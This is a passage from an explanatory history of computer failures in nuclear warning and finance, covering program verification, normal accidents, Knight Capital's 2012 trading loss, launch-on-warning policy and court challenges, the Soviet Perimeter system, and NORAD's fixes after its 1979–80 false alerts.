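Parnas replied in a 1987 essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, that the stations would still have to share data to track missiles and pick out decoys, so much of the complexity would remain. He also disputed a popular calculation that if each of three layers of defence stops 90% of the missiles that reach it, only one missile in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets through. As with the silent sensors at NORAD, the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and nobody had any basis for the 90%.

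The telephone network later provided a partial test of these claims. On 15 January 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance switches reset itself after a minor fault. When it came back, its messages triggered a software error in neighbouring switches, which reset themselves and sent out similar messages. About half of the company's long-distance calls failed for nine hours. Brooks and the others were right that a very large program can work well for years. But the 114 switches, though about as loosely coordinated as the Eastport group wanted, failed together because they all ran the same program.

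The United States never built the full system, so nobody can be certain who was right. Smaller missile defences have since worked in war, but their engineers have been able to correct them between attacks. Parnas had objected that a single massive strike would not allow this.

### A flawless proof about the wrong world

Programmers may be able to cover every input with a mathematical proof, even when they cannot test them all. In program verification, a programmer writes a specification, which is a formal description of what the program should do, and then proves that the program always meets it. One proof can cover all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of numbers.

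Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, presented *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) at a symposium on accidental nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. The paper explains what a proof of correctness leaves out, using the example of a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification says that, given *C*, the program must produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which also meets the specification. The programmer adds a condition that neither factor may be 1 and proves the new version correct too, but it returns −1 and −14.

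Both proofs are sound, but the specification left out something the programmer had in mind, and no proof can reveal that. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead, because the proof shows only that two descriptions agree.

Every program relies on a simplified model of the world that leaves some things out. Smith pointed out that automatic traffic lights often fail to detect bicycles because their designers modelled traffic as large pieces of metal. The designers of the Greenland radar had left the moon out of their model. Smith saw no reason to think that proving their program correct in 1960 would have exposed the problem. Simulations have the same weakness, because the people who write them use the same model.

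Rosenberg had anticipated some of this. She noted that a verification system cannot access a programmer's real intentions, which exist only in the programmer's head. She also feared that a very long proof would become another layer that nobody could follow.

Smith's explanation fits the Soviet alert of 1983 best. If Forden and colleagues are right about the clouds, Oko correctly detected a bright infrared source but could represent sunlight from that angle only as a missile. The explanation also fits the rules of Fedwire, which assumed that a bank receiving securities could pass them on. It fits the bank's software less well. If the specification had required the program to handle any number of transactions, an attempt to prove the program correct would have failed and revealed the limit. But if the specification had required only up to 32,000, the proof would have succeeded and the bank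 would still have ended Thursday in debt.

Researchers in verification have mostly accepted Smith's point but denied that it seriously undermines their work. When the philosopher James Fetzer published a harsher version of the argument in 1988, a group of them replied that nobody had promised certainty about physical machines, and that every engineer calculates with a model, which makes bridges safer. This is a good reply, and Smith had already conceded most of it by saying that people find many errors while attempting a proof. He objected mainly to the word "correct" and to the reassurance that generals might take from it.

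Smith estimated that verification in 1985 could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, and that missile defence would need at least ten million. Since then, computers have taken over checking the proofs, and the verified programs have grown. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the roughly 8,700-line core of an operating system meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Other researchers have verified a compiler, which translates programs into a machine's own instructions, and much of the encryption software that people use every day. Computers can now write many such proofs as well as check them, so the proofs take far less human work.

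Later tests of verified software support both sides. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) reports feeding randomly generated programs to eleven compilers and finding errors in every one. The errors in CompCert, the verified compiler, were in parts that the proof did not cover, and six years of computing time turned up none in the part it did cover. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs, which came from the specifications, the verification tools and false assumptions about the surrounding software. The proofs had removed the errors they were meant to remove, and those that remained were mostly of the kind Smith had described.

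### Small faults that combine

Parnas and Smith looked for the trouble in the program, while the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how the parts of a whole installation affect one another. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where operators misread what was happening inside the reactor and made the accident worse.

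Perrow classified systems by two properties. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. An assembly line has little of it, because when one station stops, everyone can see which one it is and what lies downstream. The second is tight coupling, in which there is no slack between steps, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so staff have time to deal with a problem in one department. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, some accidents are inevitable, however careful the staff, and he called these normal accidents. Sagan later tested this pessimistic theory on nuclear forces.

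The theory also explains why such systems are hard to manage. When parts of a system interact in surprising ways, the people on the spot need to be free to use their judgment. But tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so everyone needs to carry out fixed procedures immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both needs. Hart and Goldwater's unanswered question about checklists and judgment concerned the same difficulty.

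The June 1980 alert has the features Perrow described, because the format of the test messages made a communications fault look like a report of missiles. The Bank of New York's failure was simpler. One program broke, and the problem spread because the system was tightly coupled, with payment on delivery leaving no slack. Perrow would have called this a component failure rather than a normal accident.

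His theory, however, includes no way to measure either property. Two experts might therefore disagree about how to classify a system before an accident. Afterward, an investigator can nearly always find an interaction that nobody expected, and may then call the system complex.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented later case comes from the stock market. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 its computers lost control of its trading, and in October 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, set out what had happened in an order against the firm:

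1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left the code for it in the router, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. They did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 programmers wrote new code for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was to open on 1 August. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
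4. In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required it.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started the old code. Without its counter, it went on sending orders for shares that the customers had already received.

Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

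Once trading began, Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept running. The trouble had started on the day the new code went into use, so they suspected the code and removed it from the seven servers that had it. Their guess was reasonable but wrong, because those seven servers had been working properly. Without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on them too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The trades left Knight with billions of dollars' worth of stock positions it had never meant to take, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

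Perrow's theory fits Knight's failure better than the bank's. The dormant code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the forgotten server were each harmless alone. Weizenbaum's account also fits, because Knight was running code it had abandoned nine years earlier, and its staff no longer had that code's behaviour in mind. Forced trust had little to do with it, because the technicians knew something was wrong. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking both adequate procedures to guide staff in such an emergency and automatic controls that would have stopped the orders.

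### Machines that explain themselves

Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, wanted designers to build machines that reason in concepts people can follow. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) includes a chapter on what he called the "human window".

Chess illustrates Michie's idea. A program can play well with little stored knowledge by calculating millions of positions before each move, or with almost no calculation by looking up the best move in an enormous table. A person can do neither. A human master relies on a moderate stock of concepts and a little calculation, and only a program with a similar balance of the two can give reasons that a person can check. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had the American champion Walter Browne play a queen against a computer that defended with a rook, looking up perfect moves in a table. The queen should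 win, but the defence looked so strange that Browne failed to win within the fifty moves allowed. After studying the position, he tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move.

Michie thought explanation should be part of the purpose of an expert system, which he defined in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* as a "knowledge-based source of advice and explanation". He wrote that the critical problem was getting knowledge out of human experts in a form complete enough for a computer. He hoped to solve it with programs that worked out the rules from examples of experts' decisions.

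Michie's proposal that computers explain their reasoning would probably not have helped in these cases. NORAD's computers had correctly found no missiles and would have reported this. The error arose later, in a device that did no reasoning and might also have corrupted an explanation sent through it. An explanation can describe only the reasoning a program is supposed to follow, so it protects better against bad rules than against broken parts. Someone must also read the explanation, and Knight's computers had named the faulty function in plain English 97 times to no effect. *Good Data Going Bad*, a magazine column of the period, linked Michie's proposal to a NORAD alert and to Weizenbaum's despair, and noted that the machines could explain their reasoning only "assuming they are allowed time".

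### Were the faults really incomprehensible?

A simple objection to all these theories is that the faults were ordinary. A chip failed, a program had a limit, and a technician missed a server. Investigators later explained each fault in a page or two. On this view, Weizenbaum and his followers treated routine engineering failures as mysterious, and the remedy is standard engineering practice, such as a separate test computer, a different message format, or a second technician to check the first one's work.

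The objection is right about the remedies, since any of these precautions would have been easier to adopt than a new philosophy of computing and would probably have prevented the accident in question. It is also right that nobody has shown these systems to be impossible to understand. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This mathematical limit does not prevent an engineer from analysing one particular program, and it played no part in the four American cases. Systems that learn from data are better candidates for systems that nobody can explain even with ample time, but none of the systems in these cases learned from data.

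Some of these failures have never been fully explained. NORAD never made the suspect chip fail again and could not reproduce how the 1979 test attack had reached the live screens. The exact mechanism at the Bank of New York is still uncertain. More importantly, even if a system can be fully understood in principle, an explanation that arrives afterwards is no use to the people on duty, as Wiener said in 1960.

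The table separates two things that operators might need to know, which are that the output is wrong and why it is wrong.

| Case | Time to see that something was wrong | Time to find the cause | Could people safely wait or stop the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | About 1 minute | Never completely found | Yes, while the sensors showed nothing |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | About 3 minutes | 4 days, to the multiplexer | Yes, for the same reason |
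| Bank of New York, 1985 | Hours | About a day and a half, to a repair | Only by leaving other firms short of cash |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Within the 45 minutes | Too late for the first repair | Yes, but no procedure told them to |

Nobody found the cause in any of these cases before the danger had passed or the damage was done. At NORAD this did not matter much, because officers could reject a number without knowing where it had come from. They needed only an independent source to compare it with and permission not to take drastic action. The technicians at Knight probably knew more about their router than a duty officer at SAC knew about multiplexers. Their knowledge led them to try to repair the system while it was running, when someone who knew only that it was losing money might have switched it off.

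People can therefore control a machine effectively with less understanding than Rosenberg and Weizenbaum supposed, if the machine has a safe state and they can tell when to use it. The Bank of New York had no safe state, and Petrov had only weak evidence that his computer was wrong.

Smith similarly argued that all reasoning relies on partial models, so a person who has a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should worry us as much as a computer in the same position. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. Extra time can make up for a great deal of ignorance, as it had for the New York Fed with its undocumented securities programs.

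## Was the decision to launch nuclear weapons ever left to a computer?

American law never authorised a computer to launch nuclear weapons. The president alone could order their use and needed nobody's consent. According to *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), the "football", which holds nuclear weapons information and secure communications equipment, has stayed with the president in some form since the 1960s. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington, but this still left the decision to people. Much of the arrangement still rests on custom. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) warns that the law is ambiguous and the norms are fragile.

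Several people also had to carry out the order. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, explained that for a Minuteman missile to launch, two pairs of Air Force officers had to match a coded order against the codes at their sites and turn their keys within a few seconds. By 1987, according to Borning, every American nuclear weapon except the submarines' missiles had a lock that opened only with a code from higher authority. These precautions protect against a launch that nobody ordered, but they don't help if a president gives a genuine order because a computer has reported an attack that isn't happening.

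The president was legally free to disbelieve such a report, but whether he would have time to check it depended mostly on how long the missiles took to arrive.

### Thirty minutes, less everything else

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. The alternative is to ride out any attack and retaliate only once it is certain that an attack has taken place. Officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". Some writers use it as a synonym, while others reserve it for a launch after stronger confirmation, from several sensors or from the first explosions.

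A country that wants to launch its missiles before an attack hits their silos has to complete every step while the attacking missiles are in flight. Missiles from Soviet territory took about 30 minutes. For missiles launched from submarines, Phillips's *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* gives ten minutes or less, and Campbell's *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (1985) gives fifteen.

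The table uses the longer figure for submarines. Satellites detect a launch within seconds, but computers need a few minutes, counted here as two, to process the data. Radars detect intercontinental missiles about 15 minutes into their flight. The remaining durations are assumptions: three minutes for NORAD's assessment (the time its first all clear took on 3 June 1980), three to reach and brief the president, and five to send the order, check its codes and launch the missiles. In the second column, officers brief the president while waiting for the radar.

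| Minutes | Intercontinental missiles, satellites only | Intercontinental missiles, radar as well | Submarine missiles, satellites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Until the sensors report | −2 | −15 | −2 |
| Assessment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Sending and carrying out the order | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **17** | **7** | **2** |

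Seventeen minutes is generous, because it assumes that the president answers at once and that nobody makes a mistake. Waiting for the radar, the independent check on the satellites, takes ten of those minutes. Campbell also gave two minutes for the decision in a submarine attack, but his figures should be treated with some caution because he put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at two hours. If the submarine missiles took only ten minutes, time would run out three minutes before the president could begin to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

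Submarine and intercontinental missile attacks could also overlap. A submarine's missile might hit Washington when the intercontinental missiles were less than halfway to the silos, so a president who stayed in the White House would have only until the submarine's missile arrived to decide whether to launch.

SAC's alert on 3 June 1980 lasted slightly longer than the flight of a Soviet missile. People can take longer than that to cancel a false message, even when they know it is false. Campbell wrote that in February 1971 a NORAD operator accidentally sent a real emergency message, with the correct code for the day, ordering radio and television stations off the air. It took forty minutes to find and send the code that cancelled it.

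### Why anyone wanted a quick launch

By the 1980s missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. Half the warheads from the old Titan II would land within about 1,300 metres of the target, compared with 280 metres for the Minuteman III. Soviet missiles had improved about as much. Planners on both sides feared that a first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles before launch.

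Schaefer described three remedies that the Pentagon considered. It could shoot down the incoming warheads, shuttle its own missiles among many shelters so that the enemy could not find them, or launch before the warheads arrived. The first two were expensive and would take years. The third, launch on warning, needed little new hardware, and if it worked, the attacker would have wasted its warheads on empty silos.

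The option to launch under attack might also deter an enemy even if it was never used. General Ellis of SAC testified that the United States had to keep it because the enemy "cannot be certain it will not be used". In May 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators that the new MX missiles, which were to go into old silos, would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". When senators asked whether the country was therefore moving towards launch under attack, both men refused to say.

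People are not obviously safer than machines. Campbell reported that about 115,000 Americans had duties closely connected with nuclear weapons, and that in each year from 1975 to 1977 the military removed roughly 5,000 of them, or more than 4%, for reasons such as drug abuse, negligence and mental or physical unfitness. Computers do not drink or panic, and he thought it easy to see why planners wanted more of them.

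The physicist Richard Garwin worked out a cautious version of the policy, which the United States would use only if its submarines had become vulnerable. About 50 Minuteman missiles would launch unarmed after a warning from several infrared satellites, and their warheads would arm only if they received a coded command in flight. Planners would settle the whole response beforehand, so the president or a deputy would decide only whether a massive attack was really under way. If the warning was false, the country would lose the 50 missiles, but the launch need not kill anyone.

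Garwin also calculated the risk that random electrical noise would imitate a launch code. Suppose that the missiles receive 1,000 random signals a minute, or about 526 million a year, and that a single 20-digit code is enough to fire them. The chance of an accidental match in any year is:

526,000,000 ÷ 10²⁰ ≈ 1 in 190 billion

Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading", because it leaves out everything else that might go wrong. A random signal was never the most likely cause of a mistaken launch. A president who believed one of NORAD's false messages would have sent the correct code. Garwin's plan also relied on satellites alone, without the radar check, which would have left it vulnerable to a false alert like the Soviet one of 1983. Soviet officers who detected 50 approaching missiles could not have known that the warheads were unarmed.

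Others objected to the policy on strategic grounds. Two-thirds of American nuclear forces were on submarines and bombers, and Paul Warnke, a former arms control negotiator, saw no advantage for an aggressor in attacking the other third. The RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, complained in a 1979 report that launch under attack would let the Soviet Union control when the United States used its missiles. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that it was unacceptable to leave the decision to launch to a "preprogrammed President". William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research until 1981 and a great enthusiast for military electronics, said that he could not discuss the option "without breaking into tears". Colonel Odom, who had listened in on the false alerts for the White House, advised removing the option from the US nuclear war plan, according to the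 National Security Archive (2019).

Some critics opposed launch on warning in order to argue for the MX missile. Schaefer, who wanted neither, noticed *The Economist* doing this when it called launch on warning "madness."

### Borning's argument from testing

In 1987 Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, turned arguments like those of Parnas and Smith against launch on warning:

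1. The designers of a warning system have to specify what it should do in every situation, and for a system this complex they cannot foresee them all.
2. Simulations and planned tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so the rest come to light only through long use under real conditions.
3. Routine use in peacetime will expose some mistakes, such as forgetting about the moon. The system's most important task, however, is to work in a severe crisis, with both superpowers' forces on high alert.
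4. Nobody can test it under those conditions without having many such crises, which would be far too dangerous.
5. Its reliability in a crisis therefore cannot be established, and a country should not adopt a policy that assumes it will work without failure.

Borning placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to rely on the system, and since a failure could start a nuclear war, he demanded a higher standard of reliability than for any other computer system. He accepted that nuclear forces needed computers and that engineers could make the existing ones much better. For example, NORAD had sent its warnings without even the standard checks for transmission errors. But he cited an estimate that 20 to 50% of program fixes introduce a new error. Programmers would also have to keep changing the software as long as the arms race kept changing the weapons.

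The little testing that took place went badly. In 1977 exercises, only 38% of attempts to use the military's worldwide command computers succeeded. The writer Daniel Ford once asked General Paul Wagoner, who ran combat operations at NORAD, to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon's command centre. Wagoner picked it up and nothing happened. He explained that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

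Borning expected that a country with a launch-on-warning policy would switch it on only in a crisis. He thought this would amount to admitting that nobody fully trusted the warnings, and would put a doubtful system in charge when a false warning is hardest to dismiss.

The most serious problem with Borning's argument is that it also counts against waiting to retaliate. A country that waits until after an attack needs communications that still work after nuclear explosions, and nobody can test those either. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a huge area. A 1962 test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, 800 miles away. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, proposed that the United States wait 24 hours after an attack before any retaliation. Borning thought this would make crises much more stable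 but conceded that the command system might not survive that long.

A warning system that fails under launch on warning may start a war, whereas communications that fail after an attack prevent the country from retaliating as planned in a war that has already begun. This difference favours waiting, unless the enemy learns how fragile the communications are and decides to attack because of it.

The official answer to such critics was the one Hart and Goldwater gave in 1980, that the country depended on its computers but they did not control it. This was fair for the false alerts, when officers lost nothing by waiting, but launch on warning makes waiting risky. Blair told Congress in the mid-1980s that official doctrine was a poor guide to what the forces would do, and that the United States was already "operationally geared for launch on warning". He thought the warning system tolerated faults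 fairly well, but not well enough to justify relying on it so heavily.

### The critics go to court

Much of this criticism came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which began in 1981 as an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, and became a formal body two years later. Smith was a founder and its first president. The group campaigned against Reagan's missile defence and published a critique of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a $600 million programme that included artificial intelligence for managing battles. The head of the Pentagon agency running the programme wrote a reply. The group gave its first Norbert Wiener award to Parnas in 1987 and its second to Weizenbaum in 1988. It later turned to privacy and civil liberties, and dissolved in 2013.

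Its members had more professional knowledge of how large programs fail than most defence officials, but no special knowledge of Soviet intentions or secret war plans. They also read and helped with one another's work. Borning, for example, thanked Parnas, Neumann and Clifford Johnson for help with his article. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than separate investigations would have been.

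Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, took the argument to court with the group's backing, suing Weinberger for a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional. His complaint covered any procedures that might launch nuclear missiles in peacetime in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed an attack.

Johnson argued that only Congress can declare war, so the executive could not set up procedures that might start one in response to a computer's mistake. He also argued that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, a role that requires judgment, so the president could not hand it to a machine. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded in the court of appeals that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but said that nothing Congress did could fix the second.

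The government's lawyer, John Penrose, argued that launch on warning was not a matter for the courts. He did not defend it as wise. Under the political question doctrine, American judges do not decide matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president, or for which the law supplies no workable standard. Penrose said that nuclear strategy fit both descriptions. He added that Congress had approved any such capability by funding it.

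The judges tested both sides at the hearing in July 1985. One asked whether the president would have had to wait for bombs to fall before ordering fighters to intercept foreign bombers over American soil. Penrose said no, and the example shows that a country may defend itself on a warning. It applies less well to nuclear missiles, because a pilot sent to intercept a bomber can look at it before attacking. Another judge suggested that a plan to let a computer decide might itself be a decision to go to war. Brisson had most trouble when the judges asked whether the capability already existed. She first said that it did, then agreed that it was still in development, and finally said that the complaint might need amending.

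Johnson lost on that point. The trial court had dismissed the case because it raised political issues. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and said federal courts cannot give advice about hypothetical policies.

According to General Ellis, the option deterred the Soviet Union because nobody outside the government could be sure whether the United States would use it. That uncertainty also made it impossible for Johnson to prove that there was a policy to challenge.

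Johnson filed a second suit in 1986, alleging that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He now argued that this unlawfully passed the president's powers to subordinates, because the president would have no time to decide. This was a better argument than the one about computers. No known American procedure launched missiles without people, but the time available was so short that it is plausible officers would in practice have decided for the president. He lost again in 1988, in an appeals court opinion written by Judge Beezer, and no court ever ruled on whether launch on warning was lawful. Johnson kept raising the subject in the RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum that Neumann moderated, where he questioned whether the Air Force's new launch computers would be an improvement.

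### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer than the United States to handing the decision to a machine. Its leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, which went on duty in January 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was their insurance. By the most detailed accounts it worked as follows:

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on. It could not launch anything in normal times.
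2. Sensors checked for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether its links to the high command still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decided to act, they launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country.

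The second and third steps were automatic, and by most accounts the surviving missiles could launch on the broadcast order without their own crews doing anything. People switched the system on and launched the command rockets. Designers had considered a version with no crew in the bunker, but the leadership reportedly rejected it.

Blair revealed the system in *The New York Times* in October 1993. The fullest account is *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who used the private papers of a Communist Party defence official and interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter. The evidence for the command rockets is strong. In a test in November 1984, one of them sent a signal that launched an intercontinental missile hundreds of miles away. The evidence about what the officers in the bunker could decide is less certain, because it comes from the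 memories of a few insiders, and Russia has never published the officers' orders.

Even if those officers were free to refuse, they would have had little basis for doing so. They would have been underground, cut off from their commanders, and aware of the explosions only through the system's sensors. This comes close to delegating the decision to the system, even though people kept the final step.

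Perimeter was better protected against false alerts than launch on warning was. The wrong numbers on SAC's screens in 1980, or sunlight on a cloud, could not have triggered it, because it required both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. Yarynich argued that it made the world safer, because a leader who was sure of retaliation would not have to act on a doubtful warning. But it could not deter the United States while Moscow kept it secret.

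The United States had command rockets too. From the 1960s until 1991, a few Minuteman missiles carried transmitters that could broadcast a launch order, but officers had to record the order and fire the missiles. It is harder to establish whether American forces had plans to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington. Borning noted that any such plans were highly classified, and quoted Harold Brown, the former defence secretary, who wrote that an attack on the leadership ought to make the American response "an all-out, unrestrained one".

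Perimeter apparently still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on duty. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by saying that he had moved two submarines.

### Policy since the Cold War

George W. Bush and Barack Obama both questioned the quick launch, but neither took the missiles off high alert. As a candidate in May 2000, Bush called the quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", according to the National Security Archive (2001). In 2013, Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, because a surprise Soviet-style first strike had become very unlikely.

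The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States could still launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because enough of its forces would survive a first strike. The administration also promised to keep people involved in every step critical to the president's decision. As written, the policy is close to what the critics of the 1980s wanted. But the land-based missiles can still leave within minutes of an order, so a president who receives a warning will face the same deadline as in the 1980s.

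Russia is more open about its willingness to launch before incoming warheads explode. President Putin said in October 2018 that Russia would retaliate once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for its territory. The nuclear doctrine he signed in November 2024 lists "reliable" information about a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies among the conditions that permit, but do not require, nuclear use. It reserves the decision to the president.

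The 2024 version also extended this to reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other weapons that cross the border. A warning about drones or cruise missiles would be harder to interpret than one about ballistic missiles, whose paths computers can predict once their engines have stopped. Drones and cruise missiles fly low and change course, and most carry conventional explosives.

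## What did overseers change after the failures, and did it help?

The Pentagon could not give officers more time before a missile arrived, so after June 1980 it worked on the warnings and on what officers could do in response. Some repairs kept wrong numbers from leaving NORAD, while others helped people notice them or limited the harm if nobody did. Bank regulators later tried a similar mixture, though much of it had little to do with the computer failure at the Bank of New York.

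The first repair was the software trap that engineers added after 3 June, but it did not catch the same error in time on 6 June. NORAD then switched to its standby computer. The Department of Defense told Carter that this machine used completely different hardware and software, so the switch bypassed the fault before anyone had fully explained it. But NORAD's officers lost some of the displays that helped them assess an attack in detail.

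The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open between them at all times. Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that this would let officers override a false computer warning more quickly.

### Where to put the check

Hart and Goldwater listed two error-checking codes among the completed repairs. The simpler one, parity, adds a single bit to each character. In ASCII, for example, a common code for text, each character has seven bits, and the sender adds an eighth to make the total number of ones even. If the receiver counts an odd number of ones, at least one bit has changed. NORAD may have used a different character code.

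| What happens to the digit 0 | Seven bits received | Parity bit | Ones in total | Receiver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0110000 | 0 | 2 | Accept |
| Becomes 2 after the sender sets the parity bit | 0110010 | 0 | 3 | Reject |
| Becomes 2 before the sender sets the parity bit | 0110010 | 1 | 4 | Accept |
| Becomes 6 after the sender sets the parity bit | 0110110 | 0 | 4 | Accept |

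The second and third rows contain the same wrong digit. If NORAD's multiplexer had set the parity bit after its own chip had changed the 0 to a 2, SAC's computer would not have detected the error. The check has to begin before the first device that might corrupt the message and end after the last one, an approach engineers call end-to-end checking.

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, who named the principle in the early 1980s, described an example from MIT. The university's networks checked data on each link, so programmers assumed that files arrived intact. But one of the computers joining the links occasionally swapped two bytes (groups of eight bits) while data was in its memory, between checks. Over time these errors corrupted the source code of an operating system, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

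The last row of the table shows a second weakness of parity checks, which miss any error that changes an even number of bits. They could have missed the errors that produced the false counts of 9,000 missiles at Fort Ritchie on 28 May and six at the Pentagon on 6 June.

The stronger code, a cyclic redundancy check, covers the whole message. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and sends the remainder too. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. The check digits in European bank account numbers work similarly, with 97 as the divisor. If NORAD sends a count of 000 with its remainder of 0, and the count arrives as 006, the receiver gets a remainder of 6 and rejects the message. The common 16-bit version lets through about one random corruption in 65,536.

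NORAD also added programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation and compared the output with the input. These would have caught the chip's error, and probably many other errors in the same equipment. But such checks detect only changes to a message, so they would not have prevented the false alert of November 1979, when the simulated attack data arrived unaltered.

### A test message that looked like a test

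NORAD's officers had been unable to see what they were sending, so engineers gave them a display of the outgoing messages. The engineers also changed the message used to test the lines so that it contained only the status of the communications system, with no space for a number of missiles. If NORAD's equipment sent a message with missile counts, an alarm sounded in NORAD's own command post. According to the GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning.

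The new test message was probably the most effective fix for this fault. A chip that changed zeros to twos could still garble the message, but was unlikely to make it look like a warning of an attack by 200 missiles.

The new message, however, showed only that the line could carry a status report. The old one had used the attack format all day, so the staff knew that a report in that format would get through. Unless NORAD also tested that format regularly, a fault that affected only real warnings might now go unnoticed until somebody needed to send one.

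### Keeping tests away from the live system

After the simulated attack of November 1979, Harold Brown assured Carter, in the memo that Odom forwarded, that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Test data entered the live system again within four months, on two consecutive days.

The memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe two errors from March 1980. On 5 March, technicians were running simulations at a new PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast that was not yet in service. Its computer treated one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a test of NORAD's own computers, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as real. The Joint Chiefs' draft blamed the operator in Australia, but William Perry, the Pentagon's head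 of research, wrote that staff at Buckley in Colorado had given Australia the wrong instruction.

NORAD held a missile display conference each time, but no forces reacted. For the second test, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights were on, a general was watching, and the command posts were already in contact. The mistake Brown had ruled out still happened, but these precautions made it harmless.

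The lasting remedy was to move testing off the live computers. NORAD got the separate test computer it had once been refused. It was a complete copy of the Cheyenne Mountain system, located in Colorado Springs and not electrically connected to the original. The copy cost $16 million and began work on 29 September 1980. Programmers could also use it to overload new software deliberately, which would have been reckless on the live machines. Such tests might expose faults like the Bank of New York's.

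Other organisations still made similar mistakes. On 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency responded to an unannounced drill by sending a real ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had not prepared one. NORAD's repairs could not have prevented this, because the missile-warning system had not issued any alert.

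### Making SAC look at the sensors

Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater reported that "under most conditions" the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with what came directly from the sensors. Also in June 1980, the Joint Chiefs issued a broader order that commanders not raise readiness or move forces in response to computer-generated warnings until the sensors had confirmed the threat.

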